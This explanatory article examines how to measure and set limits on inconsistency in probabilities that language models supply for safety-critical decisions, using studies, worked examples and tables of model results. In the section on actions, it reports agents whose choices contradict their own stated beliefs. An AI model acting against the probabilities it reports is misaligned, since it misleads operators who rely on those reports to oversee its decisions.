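# How much inconsistency to tolerate in the probabilities an AI supplies for safety-critical decisions

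## What inconsistent AI probabilities are and why a limit is needed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a probability for almost any event, and people have started to act on these numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, list natural disasters among the events users ask about. In medicine, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models patient data from a US national health survey and asked how likely each patient was to have chronic kidney disease and whether to order a test, a decision that public health services face in practice.

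The probabilities an AI supplies often contradict one another. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, illustrate this with two outcomes of which exactly one must happen. An answer of 60% for the first and 50% for the second adds up to 110%, so at least one number is wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. This does little damage in casual conversation, but a system that decides whether to treat a patient or run a machine would be basing its decision on a wrong number. No practical system avoids all such contradictions, so whoever is responsible for the system has to set a tolerance, which is the largest measured inconsistency they will accept for a stated use.

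### Stated probabilities and coherent sets

A stated probability is the number a model returns when questioned by a fixed procedure, called the elicitation. The elicitation includes the wording of the question, its context, the answer format and the number of repetitions, and it can greatly affect how consistent the answers are. Andrews and Sarkar asked an openly available model, GPT-OSS-120B, fourteen questions about a stock's next-day return. The answers contradicted one another when each question went to a separate session, but the contradictions nearly vanished when a single query contained all fourteen. Filbry and colleagues make the same distinction and treat agreement within one chat as the weaker test. A tolerance therefore applies to a model together with its elicitation, and a result from one elicitation may not hold for another.

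A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A distribution lists every possible outcome and gives each a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the outcomes in which it happens.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives a medical example with three events. A doctor supposes that a disease appears only in people who carry at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. Suppose that a model supplied the same figures about one patient, with certainty that at least two genes are present and a 60% probability for each gene. If at least two genes are certain to be present, the expected number of genes is at least 2. But the probabilities for the individual genes imply an expected number of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. No probability distribution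 can produce both results, so the set is incoherent, although no single figure in it looks odd. The set would be coherent if each gene had a probability of two thirds, because giving each pair of genes a one-third chance of being the two present would produce every figure.

Inconsistency is any failure of stated probabilities to be coherent, including different answers to the same question when it is reworded. Much of the literature calls it "incoherence".

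### Four kinds of inconsistency

The gene figures break a law of probability, and language models break simpler ones. In one run by Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave 40.00% to a return in one range, 38.33% to a return in the next range, and 81.67% to a return in either, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. Following one rule is poor evidence that a model follows the others. A decision model in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) had an error of 0.064 on negation, but it gave "A or B" 0.137 less than the sum of its answers for A and for B. The model gave too much probability to statements that name a single label. A negation pair contains one such statement and a full set of three labels contains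 three, so this error counts once when checking the pair and three times when checking the full set.

One law matters especially for estimates that a system assembles from parts. The law of total probability equates a direct answer with an average over possible circumstances:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where z runs over the circumstances and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z holds. Say a model puts a valve fault at 10%, harm given the fault at 20%, and harm without it at 1%. The parts imply 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9%. If the model's direct answer is 0.5%, the estimate depends on how someone chose to split the question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this test on seven current models, prompted by the design of Scientist AI, a predictor whose training penalises such disagreement.

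Inconsistency can also appear in the probability of a single event, when a reworded question gets a different answer. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, makes agreement across wordings a separate requirement and applies it only to wordings that the deployer has declared equivalent. This restriction is sensible because a change of words can carry real information. But irrelevant changes can also affect the answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that a model's forecasts for a stock became less coherent when the user added the note "my phone battery is at 70%". In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), ordinary paraphrases did little harm, but presenting the same evidence in a different order changed the answers. Part of this variation is wording noise, which shrinks when one averages over wordings and repetitions. The part that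 remains after averaging is persistent inconsistency.

Another kind of inconsistency appears over time, when a model's current probability differs from the average of the probabilities it predicts it will give later. Suppose a model gives a fault a 30% probability today and gives a test an even chance of coming back positive. It also puts the fault at 50% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. Since the two results are equally likely, the probability after the test averages 35%. To be consistent, that average would have to equal today's probability. *BASIL* (2025) makes a related check. It uses a model's earlier answers to calculate the revision that Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) requires, then compares that with the revision the model made.

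He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for the same fault across many questions at once. A second model rates how confident the first is at the start and end of its reasoning, and a regression tests whether the starting figure predicts the change, which it should not for an ideal reasoner. They found that it did in most of what they tried, with answers moving further in the direction they already leaned. This method is a less direct test than the example of 30% and 35% above, because it can show a general tendency but not whether a particular answer is inconsistent, and it doesn't involve asking the model what it expected.

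Finally, a model's actions may not fit its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is favourable at any probability above one third, though they allow that risk aversion could justify the refusal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report starker cases in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where a model had to steer through a maze drawn in text. In three failures that they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used simplified diagnosis tasks to test whether a model's decision helps to predict the patient's true condition once its stated probability is known. It did, so the decisions drew on information missing from the stated probability,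 though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. If a fixed rule outside the model compares the probability with a threshold, this kind of inconsistency cannot enter at that step, but it can if the model makes the choice itself.

### What coherence leaves open

Coherence is about whether answers fit together, and coherent answers can still be wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% is coherent. Accuracy is closeness to the truth. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen. Calibration does not guarantee coherence. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a model gives the probabilities of rain and of a dry day each morning. It always answers 30% for rain, but for a dry day it answers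 100% or 0% and is always right. Both series are perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers add up to 130% or 30% every morning instead of 100%. Coherence is not evidence of careful judgment. In Dragonevskiy's experiments with a mid-sized model, near-zero inconsistency went together with near-total confidence on most items, and a model that answers 0% or 100% to everything leaves few ways for its answers to conflict.

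A stated probability may not express a belief. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues stress in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that these are not probabilities of propositions. To get the probability of a proposition, they propose asking the model whether it is true, then dividing the model's probability of agreeing by its total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. They also argue that a model trained only to continue text has no beliefs, but that later training for truthfulness may produce them. Smolin and Wilder looked at behaviour instead. They tried to predict a model's responses to sixteen different prompts from one hidden number per case, and this worked well for the most capable models. For the best of these, the model's own stated probability achieved over 90% of that predictive success.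 They offer this as a reason to find the word "belief" useful, without claiming to settle the philosophical question.

We can set a tolerance without settling what lies behind an AI's probabilities. An automatic block on a machine responds only to the number it receives, so the limit has to apply to the numbers that the decision uses. If the working system reads token probabilities, as Hofweber and colleagues do, then a test of the percentages that the model writes out in words is a test of different numbers.

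### Why the limit cannot be zero

In theory a set of probabilities is either coherent or not, and it would be natural to require coherence, but nobody can verify it in general. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations to weigh, ten give 1,024, and fifty give more than a thousand trillion. The probabilities are coherent if some set of weights on these combinations reproduces them, and Finger shows that deciding whether such weights exist is an NP-complete problem. This means, first, that coherent probabilities have a short proof. For k statements, k + 1 combinations with suitable weights are enough, and a computer can confirm them quickly, though finding them is difficult. Second, a fast method for deciding coherence would give a fast method for thousands of other problems on which none is known, because when every stated probability is 100%, the task becomes the classic one of deciding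 whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

This result concerns the worst case. Andrews and Sarkar easily compute the exact answer for their fourteen events, because the events rest on only four possible outcomes. Dragonevskiy adds that checking a fixed number of statements at a time stays manageable however long the full list grows. But such checks can miss an inconsistency, as the gene example shows. "At least two of three genes" amounts to three statements, one for each pair of genes, that at least one of the pair is present. The three figures of 60% bring the total to six. Any five of the six are coherent, so an auditor who examined them five at a time would find nothing wrong.

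Rounding can also make probabilities inconsistent. If three equally likely outcomes are each rounded to 33%, they add up to 99%. Using more decimal places nearly eliminates this error. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four, which kept the effect of rounding below 0.00005 on their scale. But a model that answers in whole percentages may return 1% for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, a threefold range, and many safety decisions involve probabilities this low.

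Inconsistency can also come from chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Paleka and colleagues remark that an election model shouldn't be discarded just because it puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next. In *Beyond Calibration*, repeating a request shifted the answer by 1.18 percentage points on average. In the stock experiment, however, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five runs, so its inconsistency had to come from something other than chance.

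Dragonevskiy offers one possible explanation for this inconsistency, based on how models learn. Suppose the training text comes from two authors who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. A model that has learned to continue this text as well as possible will answer according to the style of the question. If the author who asserts the claim wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in the other, the model will give the claim a probability of 60% or 40% depending on how someone phrases the question. More text of the same kind or a larger model would not help, because the training never compares the two answers. Real training data is messier than this example, and developers train their models further after this stage. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that some inconsistency will persist in better models unless developers train against it directly.

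### A guardrail at an industrial plant

A guardrail is a component that blocks an action when the action's estimated probability of harm is too high. In a hypothetical example, operators at an industrial plant propose changes to the control settings, such as a higher reactor temperature, and the guardrail uses a language model to estimate the probability that each change causes harm. The model builds its estimate from ten levels of sub-questions, using the answers at each level to answer the questions above. A sub-question near the top might be whether the pressure could exceed what the relief valve can release, and one near the bottom might be whether a particular sensor is reading correctly. The loss from blocking a harmless change is 1 unit, in production and staff time, and the loss from allowing a harmful one is 99 units.

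These losses determine the probability of harm above which blocking is better than allowing. At a 1% probability, allowing the change has an average loss of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 units, and blocking it has the same average loss, 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 units. Above 1%, the guardrail should block the change. Smolin and Wilder use the same rule in their kidney-disease prompts, setting the threshold at 1/(r + 1) when a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm. Their largest ratio was 19, which gives a threshold of 5%.

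A limit on inconsistency is meaningful only in relation to the decision the probabilities inform. A tolerance of 5 percentage points, for example, would let the guardrail return 0.5% for one wording of a question and 5.5% for another. If the threshold for blocking a change lay between those values, the guardrail could allow a change in the morning and block the identical change in the afternoon without exceeding the limit. With a threshold of 50%, the same tolerance would matter only for the few estimates close to 50%.

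Published cut-offs do not supply that relation. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the inconsistency is at least as bad as giving two rival parties chances of winning an election that total 110%, and they acknowledge that they had to pick some cut-off. That is reasonable enough for comparing forecasters. They also object to earlier measures that treat answers of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation as equally bad as 89% and 1%, on the grounds that both totals miss 100% by ten points. Suppose the event is "no harm" at the plant. The first pair puts the probability of harm at 50% or 60%, and the guardrail blocks the change either way, so the contradiction does not affect the decision. In the second pair, the direct estimate of harm is 1%, exactly on the guardrail's threshold, while the 89% for "no harm" implies 11%. If 11% is right, the expected loss is 10.89 units from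 letting the change through, against 0.89 from stopping it.

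## How inconsistency is measured and how large it is in current models

Setting a tolerance requires a numerical measure of inconsistency. The most direct is the distance to coherence, which is the least the stated probabilities must change to satisfy the rules of probability. A tester can compute it from the answers and the logical relations between the questions, without knowing what later happened. It can therefore be used for rare accidents, which happen too seldom for testers to check the probabilities against outcomes.

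### Finding the nearest coherent probabilities

The tester starts with a list of events and the model's probability for each, then lists the possible outcomes in enough detail that each outcome determines whether each event happens. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment on stock returns, the outcomes are four ranges for the next day's return, in units of the stock's recent standard deviation: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Four outcomes form fourteen events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and the experiment covers them all.

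A computer then looks for weights on the outcomes that come as close as possible to the model's answers. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and πⱼ for the weight of outcome j, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if outcome j belongs to event i and 0 if it does not. The distance to coherence is the smallest number t for which some set of weights satisfies

|Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ| ≤ t for every event i,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Finding t is a linear program, a type of problem in which the unknowns are only ever multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. Standard software solves such problems quickly unless the list of outcomes is very long. Andrews and Sarkar's longest forecasts covered four days, which makes 4⁴ = 256 outcomes.

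For example, the first two stock answers from the previous section, 0.4000 and 0.3833, add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third, 0.8167. If no answer may move by more than t, raising the first two and lowering the third closes at most 3t of the gap, so t must be at least 0.0334/3, or 0.0111. The other eleven answers need no larger change, so the distance for the whole set is 0.0111, or about 1.1 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar call this number the arbitrage profit because it equals the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee at the stated probabilities.

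### Measures that rank systems differently

Distance can also be measured by adding up the changes needed to make the answers coherent, and this can rank models differently from the largest gap. Suppose two models each answer ten unrelated questions and the ten negations. Model A is coherent on nine pairs, but its tenth totals 120%, so both answers in that pair have to fall by 10 percentage points. Model B's pairs all total 106%, so each of its twenty answers has to fall by 3 points. B is more consistent by the largest gap (3 points against 10), but A is more consistent by the sum (20 points against 60). *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) uses a summed distance with a weight for each question. The largest gap suits a guardrail that compares a single answer with a threshold, while the sum is more relevant to a system that adds many answers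 into one estimate.

*Beyond Calibration* reports a similar reversal in real data. It compared Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities and no text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model that wrote out its probabilities. The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should total 100%. Jev's totals missed by more than ten points in 19.0% of cases, compared with 11.9% for Qwen. But Qwen's misses were larger when they occurred, so its average miss was 12.2 points, compared with 6.4 for Jev. Qwen would therefore do better than Jev under a limit on how often a model fails a check, but worse under a limit on the average miss.

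A gap in percentage points also counts the same anywhere on the scale. Paleka and colleagues compared two pairs of probabilities for an event and its negation, 50% and 60% in the first pair and 89% and 1% in the second. Both pairs have a largest gap of 0.05. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and they count a move from 1% to 2% about as much as one from 33% to 50%. The first pair gives the event 50% directly and 40% by way of its negation, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds. The second gives 89% and 99%, a difference of 2.50. Paleka and colleagues' own measure, which is also logarithmic, gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. These logarithmic measures are more relevant to a decision with a threshold near 0% or 100%.

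Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, and models do give those answers, so Potash counted anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. The choice of bounds can decide which model ranks as more consistent. With these bounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had almost the same average inconsistency, 0.26. When Potash moved the bounds to 0.1% and 99.9%, Gemini rose to 0.37 and GLM hardly changed. In percentage points, though, Gemini was more consistent, with an average gap of 3.5 points against GLM's 4.9.

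The measured inconsistency also depends on whether the tester averages before or after calculating the distance. Kato gives the example of a model that puts an event at 0% on half of its inputs and at 100% on the rest, while always putting the negation at 50%. The average answers are 50% and 50%, which are coherent, although each individual pair totals 50% or 150%. A tester who averages the answers first will find no inconsistency, so the tester has to calculate the distance for each case and then average the distances.

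### Why more questions never lower the distance

Adding a question to the list can raise the distance but cannot lower it. If some coherent probabilities lie within t of every answer on the longer list, they remain coherent and within t when the added question is removed, so the shorter list's distance is at most t. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) proves the same property for a measure that adds up the deviations.

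The distance can rise sharply, as the gene example from the previous section shows. Any five of its six statements have a distance of zero, but all six together have a distance of 0.033, because the nearest coherent answers raise the probability for each gene to 63.3% and lower each certainty to 96.7%. Dragonevskiy turns this into a sequence of measures, the first checking two statements at a time, the next checking up to three, and so on. Each value is at least as large as the one before.

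Andrews and Sarkar observed the rise in practice when they asked GPT-OSS-120B, their main model, about two stocks at once. When each question concerns only one stock, the distance from coherence is the larger of the two stocks' distances, because nothing connects the two sets of answers. Adding sixteen questions about combinations, such as both stocks falling sharply, raised the average distance by 0.0024. Because this changed both the number of questions and the links between them, they ran another comparison in which every set had eight questions, four about one stock and four about combinations. In the linked sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to the model's answer for that event. In the dispersed sets, the combinations belonged to four different events. The linked sets were on average 0.0010 further from coherence.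 In a similar test with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021, the same as the model's average distance on the basic fourteen questions.

A distance therefore means little without the list of questions used to measure it, because anyone can get a low figure by asking few questions or unrelated ones. The industrial guardrail has ten levels of connected sub-questions, so testing only isolated pairs of a question and its negation would probably understate its inconsistency.

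### Wording noise and persistent inconsistency

Potash's experiment separates wording noise from persistent inconsistency. For each item, Potash gave a model some records and, in separate calls, asked directly for the probability of an event and asked for the parts needed to calculate it by the law of total probability. One item describes a textile plant that may close and the track records of three news sources, each either careful or careless. The correct probability that one of these sources is careful is 25.8%. The probability that the plant closes is 11.4% if that source is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. These combine to 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%, which is also the correct direct answer. Potash's measure, the residual, is the log-odds of a model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the probability calculated from the parts the model gave.

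For some items Potash put every question in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Write rᵢₖ for the residual of case i in wording k, and suppose that

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the part that persists and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². The estimates are

σ² = average over cases of the variance of rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and rᵢ₃,

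(persistent residual)² = average over cases of r̄ᵢ², minus σ²/3,

where r̄ᵢ is the mean of the three residuals. The subtraction is necessary because a mean of three noisy values still has a third of the noise variance. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

Two invented cases illustrate the formulas. The first has residuals of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and the second has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so they would look equally inconsistent if only the first wording were tested. In the first case, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.16. The squared mean minus a third of the variance is 0.01 − 0.053, which is negative, so the persistent part is zero. In the second, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.01, so the persistent part is √(0.16 − 0.003), or about 0.40. A real estimate needs more than one case, and Potash used 83.

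The table gives results for seven models. The two columns of average gaps cover 90 items in one wording, and the other two cover the 83 cases in three wordings. Figures are in log-odds unless the heading gives percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Average gap in percentage points | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
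| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and similar noise, but the estimates suggest that they need different remedies. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging over several wordings should remove much of its inconsistency. Gemini's residuals scatter around nonzero values, which asking again does not change. However, the intervals are wide, and those for Gemini and GLM overlap. The estimate of zero for Claude Opus 5.5 is also uncertain, since its interval includes GPT's 0.08.

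Averages don't show how unevenly inconsistency is spread across items, which a safety engineer would want to know. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items, with a median gap of 0.013, but repeatedly wrong on a few. The best two models had median gaps of 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, far below their averages, so a minority of items produced most of their inconsistency too. For most models, the persistent part of the inconsistency varied from item to item and had little common direction, so adding a fixed amount to every answer would not correct it.

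The gap depended heavily on the type of question. When an artificial item stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gap was largest when the item described its sources only in words ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the event was a chain of linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same two models had gaps of 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal fault-diagnosis items, where the only unknown was which of three causes was present, so verbal descriptions alone were not the main difficulty. The questions put to a plant guardrail are more like the linked claims. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT and Opus reasoned for about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, and DeepSeek for about 16,900. When Potash compared the three wordings of one question, the wording that led to more reasoning was neither more nor less consistent.

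The split between noise and persistent inconsistency depends on which wordings are compared. Potash's three wordings are close to synonyms. Presenting the evidence in another order or asking the question in the negative, as a working system might, may produce differences that neither column of the table includes.

### Stock forecasts and a commercial decision model

The earliest tests of language models checked selected rules one at a time. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were inconsistent on simple checks such as negation. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten rules. They found that OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

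Andrews and Sarkar's test covers every relation among its fourteen events at once. They tested fifteen models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average distance from a model's answers to a coherent set ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral Small 3.2's answers coherent would mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B is not representative, since Andrews and Sarkar chose it as their main model after early exploration suggested that it was particularly coherent. Even so, its distance reached 0.01, five times its average, on 6 of the 100 combinations.

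These figures changed with the prompt. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the past frequency of each range brought its answers closer to coherence, but telling it to count those frequencies and start from them made its answers much less coherent. Adding a relevant news headline also made them less coherent, so more information does not reliably make answers more consistent. For questions about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the distance from coherence was between 0.007 and 0.008. The outcomes of those questions are still unknown, which confirms that the method can measure consistency where accuracy cannot be checked.

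*Beyond Calibration* tests Jev, a system built to supply probabilities for automatic decisions, on 160 items that each have exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide what medical abstracts imply about a research question. Jev received ten questions about each item. Nine covered the three labels in turn, asking whether the label applies, whether it does not, and whether one of the other two does. The tenth asked which of the three is correct.

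When Jev judged the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 114% on average, and the total exceeded 100% on 159 of the 160 items. Removing the excess equally would lower each probability by almost 5 percentage points. Chance explains little of this inconsistency. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should total 100%, and Jev's totals were off by 6.4 points. Using repeated requests, the researchers estimated that a coherent system with Jev's randomness would be off by 1.3 points, about a fifth as much. They did not test paraphrases, so part of the remaining error may be noise from how the questions were worded.

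When Jev was asked which label was correct, its probabilities always added up to 1 because that format forces them to, but they differed from its separate yes-or-no answers by 9 percentage points on average. Kato reports a larger gap from TypeSafe's own documentation, where one question received 22% as a single probability and 1% as a choice between yes and no. The documentation advised users not to expect separate answers to obey arithmetic identities. Dragonevskiy found a similar weakness in small language models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). Their answers were nearly coherent within one question format, but changing the format or negating the question produced distances of up to 0.15.

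Results also vary by rule within one model. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in 50 English items, and the other two made this error in 5% and 10% of cases. Yet all five failed between 28% and 33% of checks on whether the probability of an event moves in the right direction as its cause gets stronger. This second rule is an assumption about how the world works, not a law of probability, so a model can break it and still be coherent. An operator would still want an estimate of how harm depends on temperature to follow it.

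These studies differ in their questions, prompts and scales, so their figures do not form a single ranking. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's 0.2 percentage points and GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.5 come from tests of different laws on different material.

### Inconsistency in updates

None of these distances covers inconsistency over time, between a model's current probability and the ones it expects to give later. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, propose the incoherence ratio for this purpose. The tester draws an imaginary observation from the model's own predictions, lets the model update on it, and records how far the prediction moved. After many rounds, with a fresh start each time,

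Ψ = (average movement)² / (variance of the movements).

The variance measures how much the movement depends on what the model observed. For a coherent model, the average movement would be zero.

In the previous section's fault example, the probability started at 30% and had an even chance of rising to 50% or falling to 20%. The movements of +0.20 and −0.10 have an average of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0225. Ψ is the squared average divided by the variance, which is 0.0025/0.0225, or 1/9. Dividing Ψ by 1 + Ψ gives the share of the mean squared movement that is systematic, here one tenth. The observations have to be drawn from the model's own predictions. With real data, a model that predicted the wrong readings would appear to drift even if it updated perfectly, so the measure would mix inconsistency with error.

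*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines a condition similar to the one He and colleagues test, but for a model that repeatedly generates answers and reads them back. The incoherence ratio applies to a particular prediction and a particular update, which makes it more suitable for setting a tolerance. But Reason and colleagues applied it to statistical methods and models for tables of data, not to chat models. Exact Bayesian methods scored about zero, as they should. On regression problems, the median was 0.47 for a nearest-neighbour method and 0.71 for BART, which adds up many small decision trees and is Bayesian by design. The ratio for a single method could differ more than tenfold between datasets, so Reason and colleagues use it only to rank methods on the same problem.

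The ratio also leaves out the absolute size of the shift. Suppose a more informative test for the fault moved the model's probability from 30% to either 70% or 0%. The average after the test is still 35%, so the inconsistency is still 5 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 1/9 to 1/49 because the movements are larger. A guardrail compares a probability with a threshold, so a limit on the average movement is safer than a limit on the ratio alone.

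### The shortage of evidence at low probabilities

Potash kept only items whose correct probabilities, for both the event and the circumstances behind it, lay between 10% and 90%. Answers near 0 or 1 have little room to differ, so including them would have made consistency too easy to achieve. The plant guardrail has a threshold of 1%, and many safety thresholds are lower, so the best measurements of current models exclude the range where these decisions are made.

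Extrapolating the gaps to low probabilities requires a guess, because Potash's data cannot show whether they stay constant in log-odds or in percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08 in log-odds, or 1.5 percentage points. If the log-odds gap stays constant, an estimate of 1% might have been 1.08% by another route, which is a negligible difference for most purposes. If the percentage-point gap stays constant, it might have been 2.5%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the corresponding figures are 1.4% and 7.1%.

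Potash's bounds on the log-odds would also hide some of the inconsistency. In the earlier example of a valve fault, the direct 0.5% and the implied 2.9% differ by 1.78 in log-odds. Counting 0.5% as 1% reduces the difference to 1.08. A test for the guardrail would need bounds well below the guardrail's threshold and questions whose answers lie near that threshold.

*Beyond Calibration* reports a little evidence on probabilities nearer 0% and 100%. When Jev put a statement at 10% or less, or at 90% or more, the sum of its probabilities for the statement and its negation differed from 100% by 1.8 points on average, compared with 14.2 points for its least confident answers. The gap was also smaller in log-odds, at 0.24 compared with 0.64. But 1.8 points is nearly twice the guardrail's threshold. And none of Jev's 4,320 yes-or-no answers in the study was below 1%, so if the guardrail relied on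 Jev, it might never receive an estimate clearly on the safe side of its threshold.

When a model's answers are all near the extremes, the gaps between them may also be small simply because the answers vary little. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that two common ways of obtaining a model's confidence produced scores bunched near 100%, which made the answers look more consistent than they were. With a method that used more of the scale, answers broke the rule that a statement cannot be more probable than something it implies in 31% of checks. Equivalent questions should also get the same confidence, but violations of this rule became more frequent with more samples from the model, so sampling noise did not cause them.

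## What a measured inconsistency shows about error

When two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the size of the disagreement gives a minimum for the error. Let the two results be a and b, and let q be the correct probability. The gap between a and b cannot be larger than the two errors combined:

|a − b| ≤ |a − q| + |b − q|.

If a and b differ by ε, the larger error is therefore at least ε/2. This holds even when nobody knows q.

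One of Potash's items gives the records of 300 batteries from two production lines and asks how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, but the parts it supplied in separate calls combine to 60.5%. The two results differ by about 6.9 percentage points, so at least one had to be wrong by 3.4 points or more. The parts were right, and the direct answer was wrong by the full 6.9 points. The model had reported the success rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly, most of which came from the line where slow charging worked better.

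The same reasoning applies to longer lists of questions. The correct probabilities are coherent, so at least one stated answer must be wrong by at least the distance to coherence.

Agreement puts no such limit on error. If DeepSeek had made the same mistake in both routes, the gap would have been zero and both results would have been wrong by 6.9 points. Similarly, the plant guardrail would be perfectly coherent if it put the probability of harm at 0% and the probability of no harm at 100% for every proposed change. But if 2% of the changes are harmful, allowing them all would lose 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 units per change on average, about twice the 0.98 units lost by blocking everything. A guardrail that classified every change correctly would also give coherent answers of 0% or 100%, so a consistency test could not distinguish it from the one that allows everything.

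### Inconsistency as a sign of error

In practice, inconsistent answers tend to be less accurate. Potash could check this because the correct probability for every item can be computed. For each model, the table compares the direct answer's error in consistent cases (a gap of at most 0.1 between the two routes) with its error in inconsistent ones (a gap above 0.5), out of 130 cases. Gaps and errors are in log-odds. The rank correlation between gap and error would be 1 if sorting the cases by either gave the same order, and about 0 if the two were unrelated.

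| Model | Rank correlation of gap and error | Average error, consistent cases | Average error, inconsistent cases | Number of inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
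| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

The errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times larger in the inconsistent cases, although the lowest ratio rests on only two of them. Part of this relation is mechanical, as Potash points out. The inequality above also holds in log-odds, so when the gap is more than 0.5, the two routes' errors must add up to more than 0.5. But the inequality does not show which route is wrong, and the direct answer could in principle have been just as accurate in the inconsistent cases as in the others.

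Difficulty probably explains some of the rest. Average errors were between 0.07 and 0.13 on items that stated every number, and between 0.63 and 0.72 on items that used only verbal descriptions. Most models also had larger gaps on the verbal items. A large gap may therefore often mean that the question is hard, which is a useful warning for an operator but weak evidence that reducing the gap would reduce the error.

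The warning also doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Gemini's answers were inconsistent, its direct answer was usually worse than the one calculated from parts, with an average error of 1.68 compared with 1.25. Haiku's direct answer was usually better, with an average error of 0.89 compared with 1.41. An operator who always trusted the calculated answer in these cases would reduce Gemini's average error but increase Haiku's.

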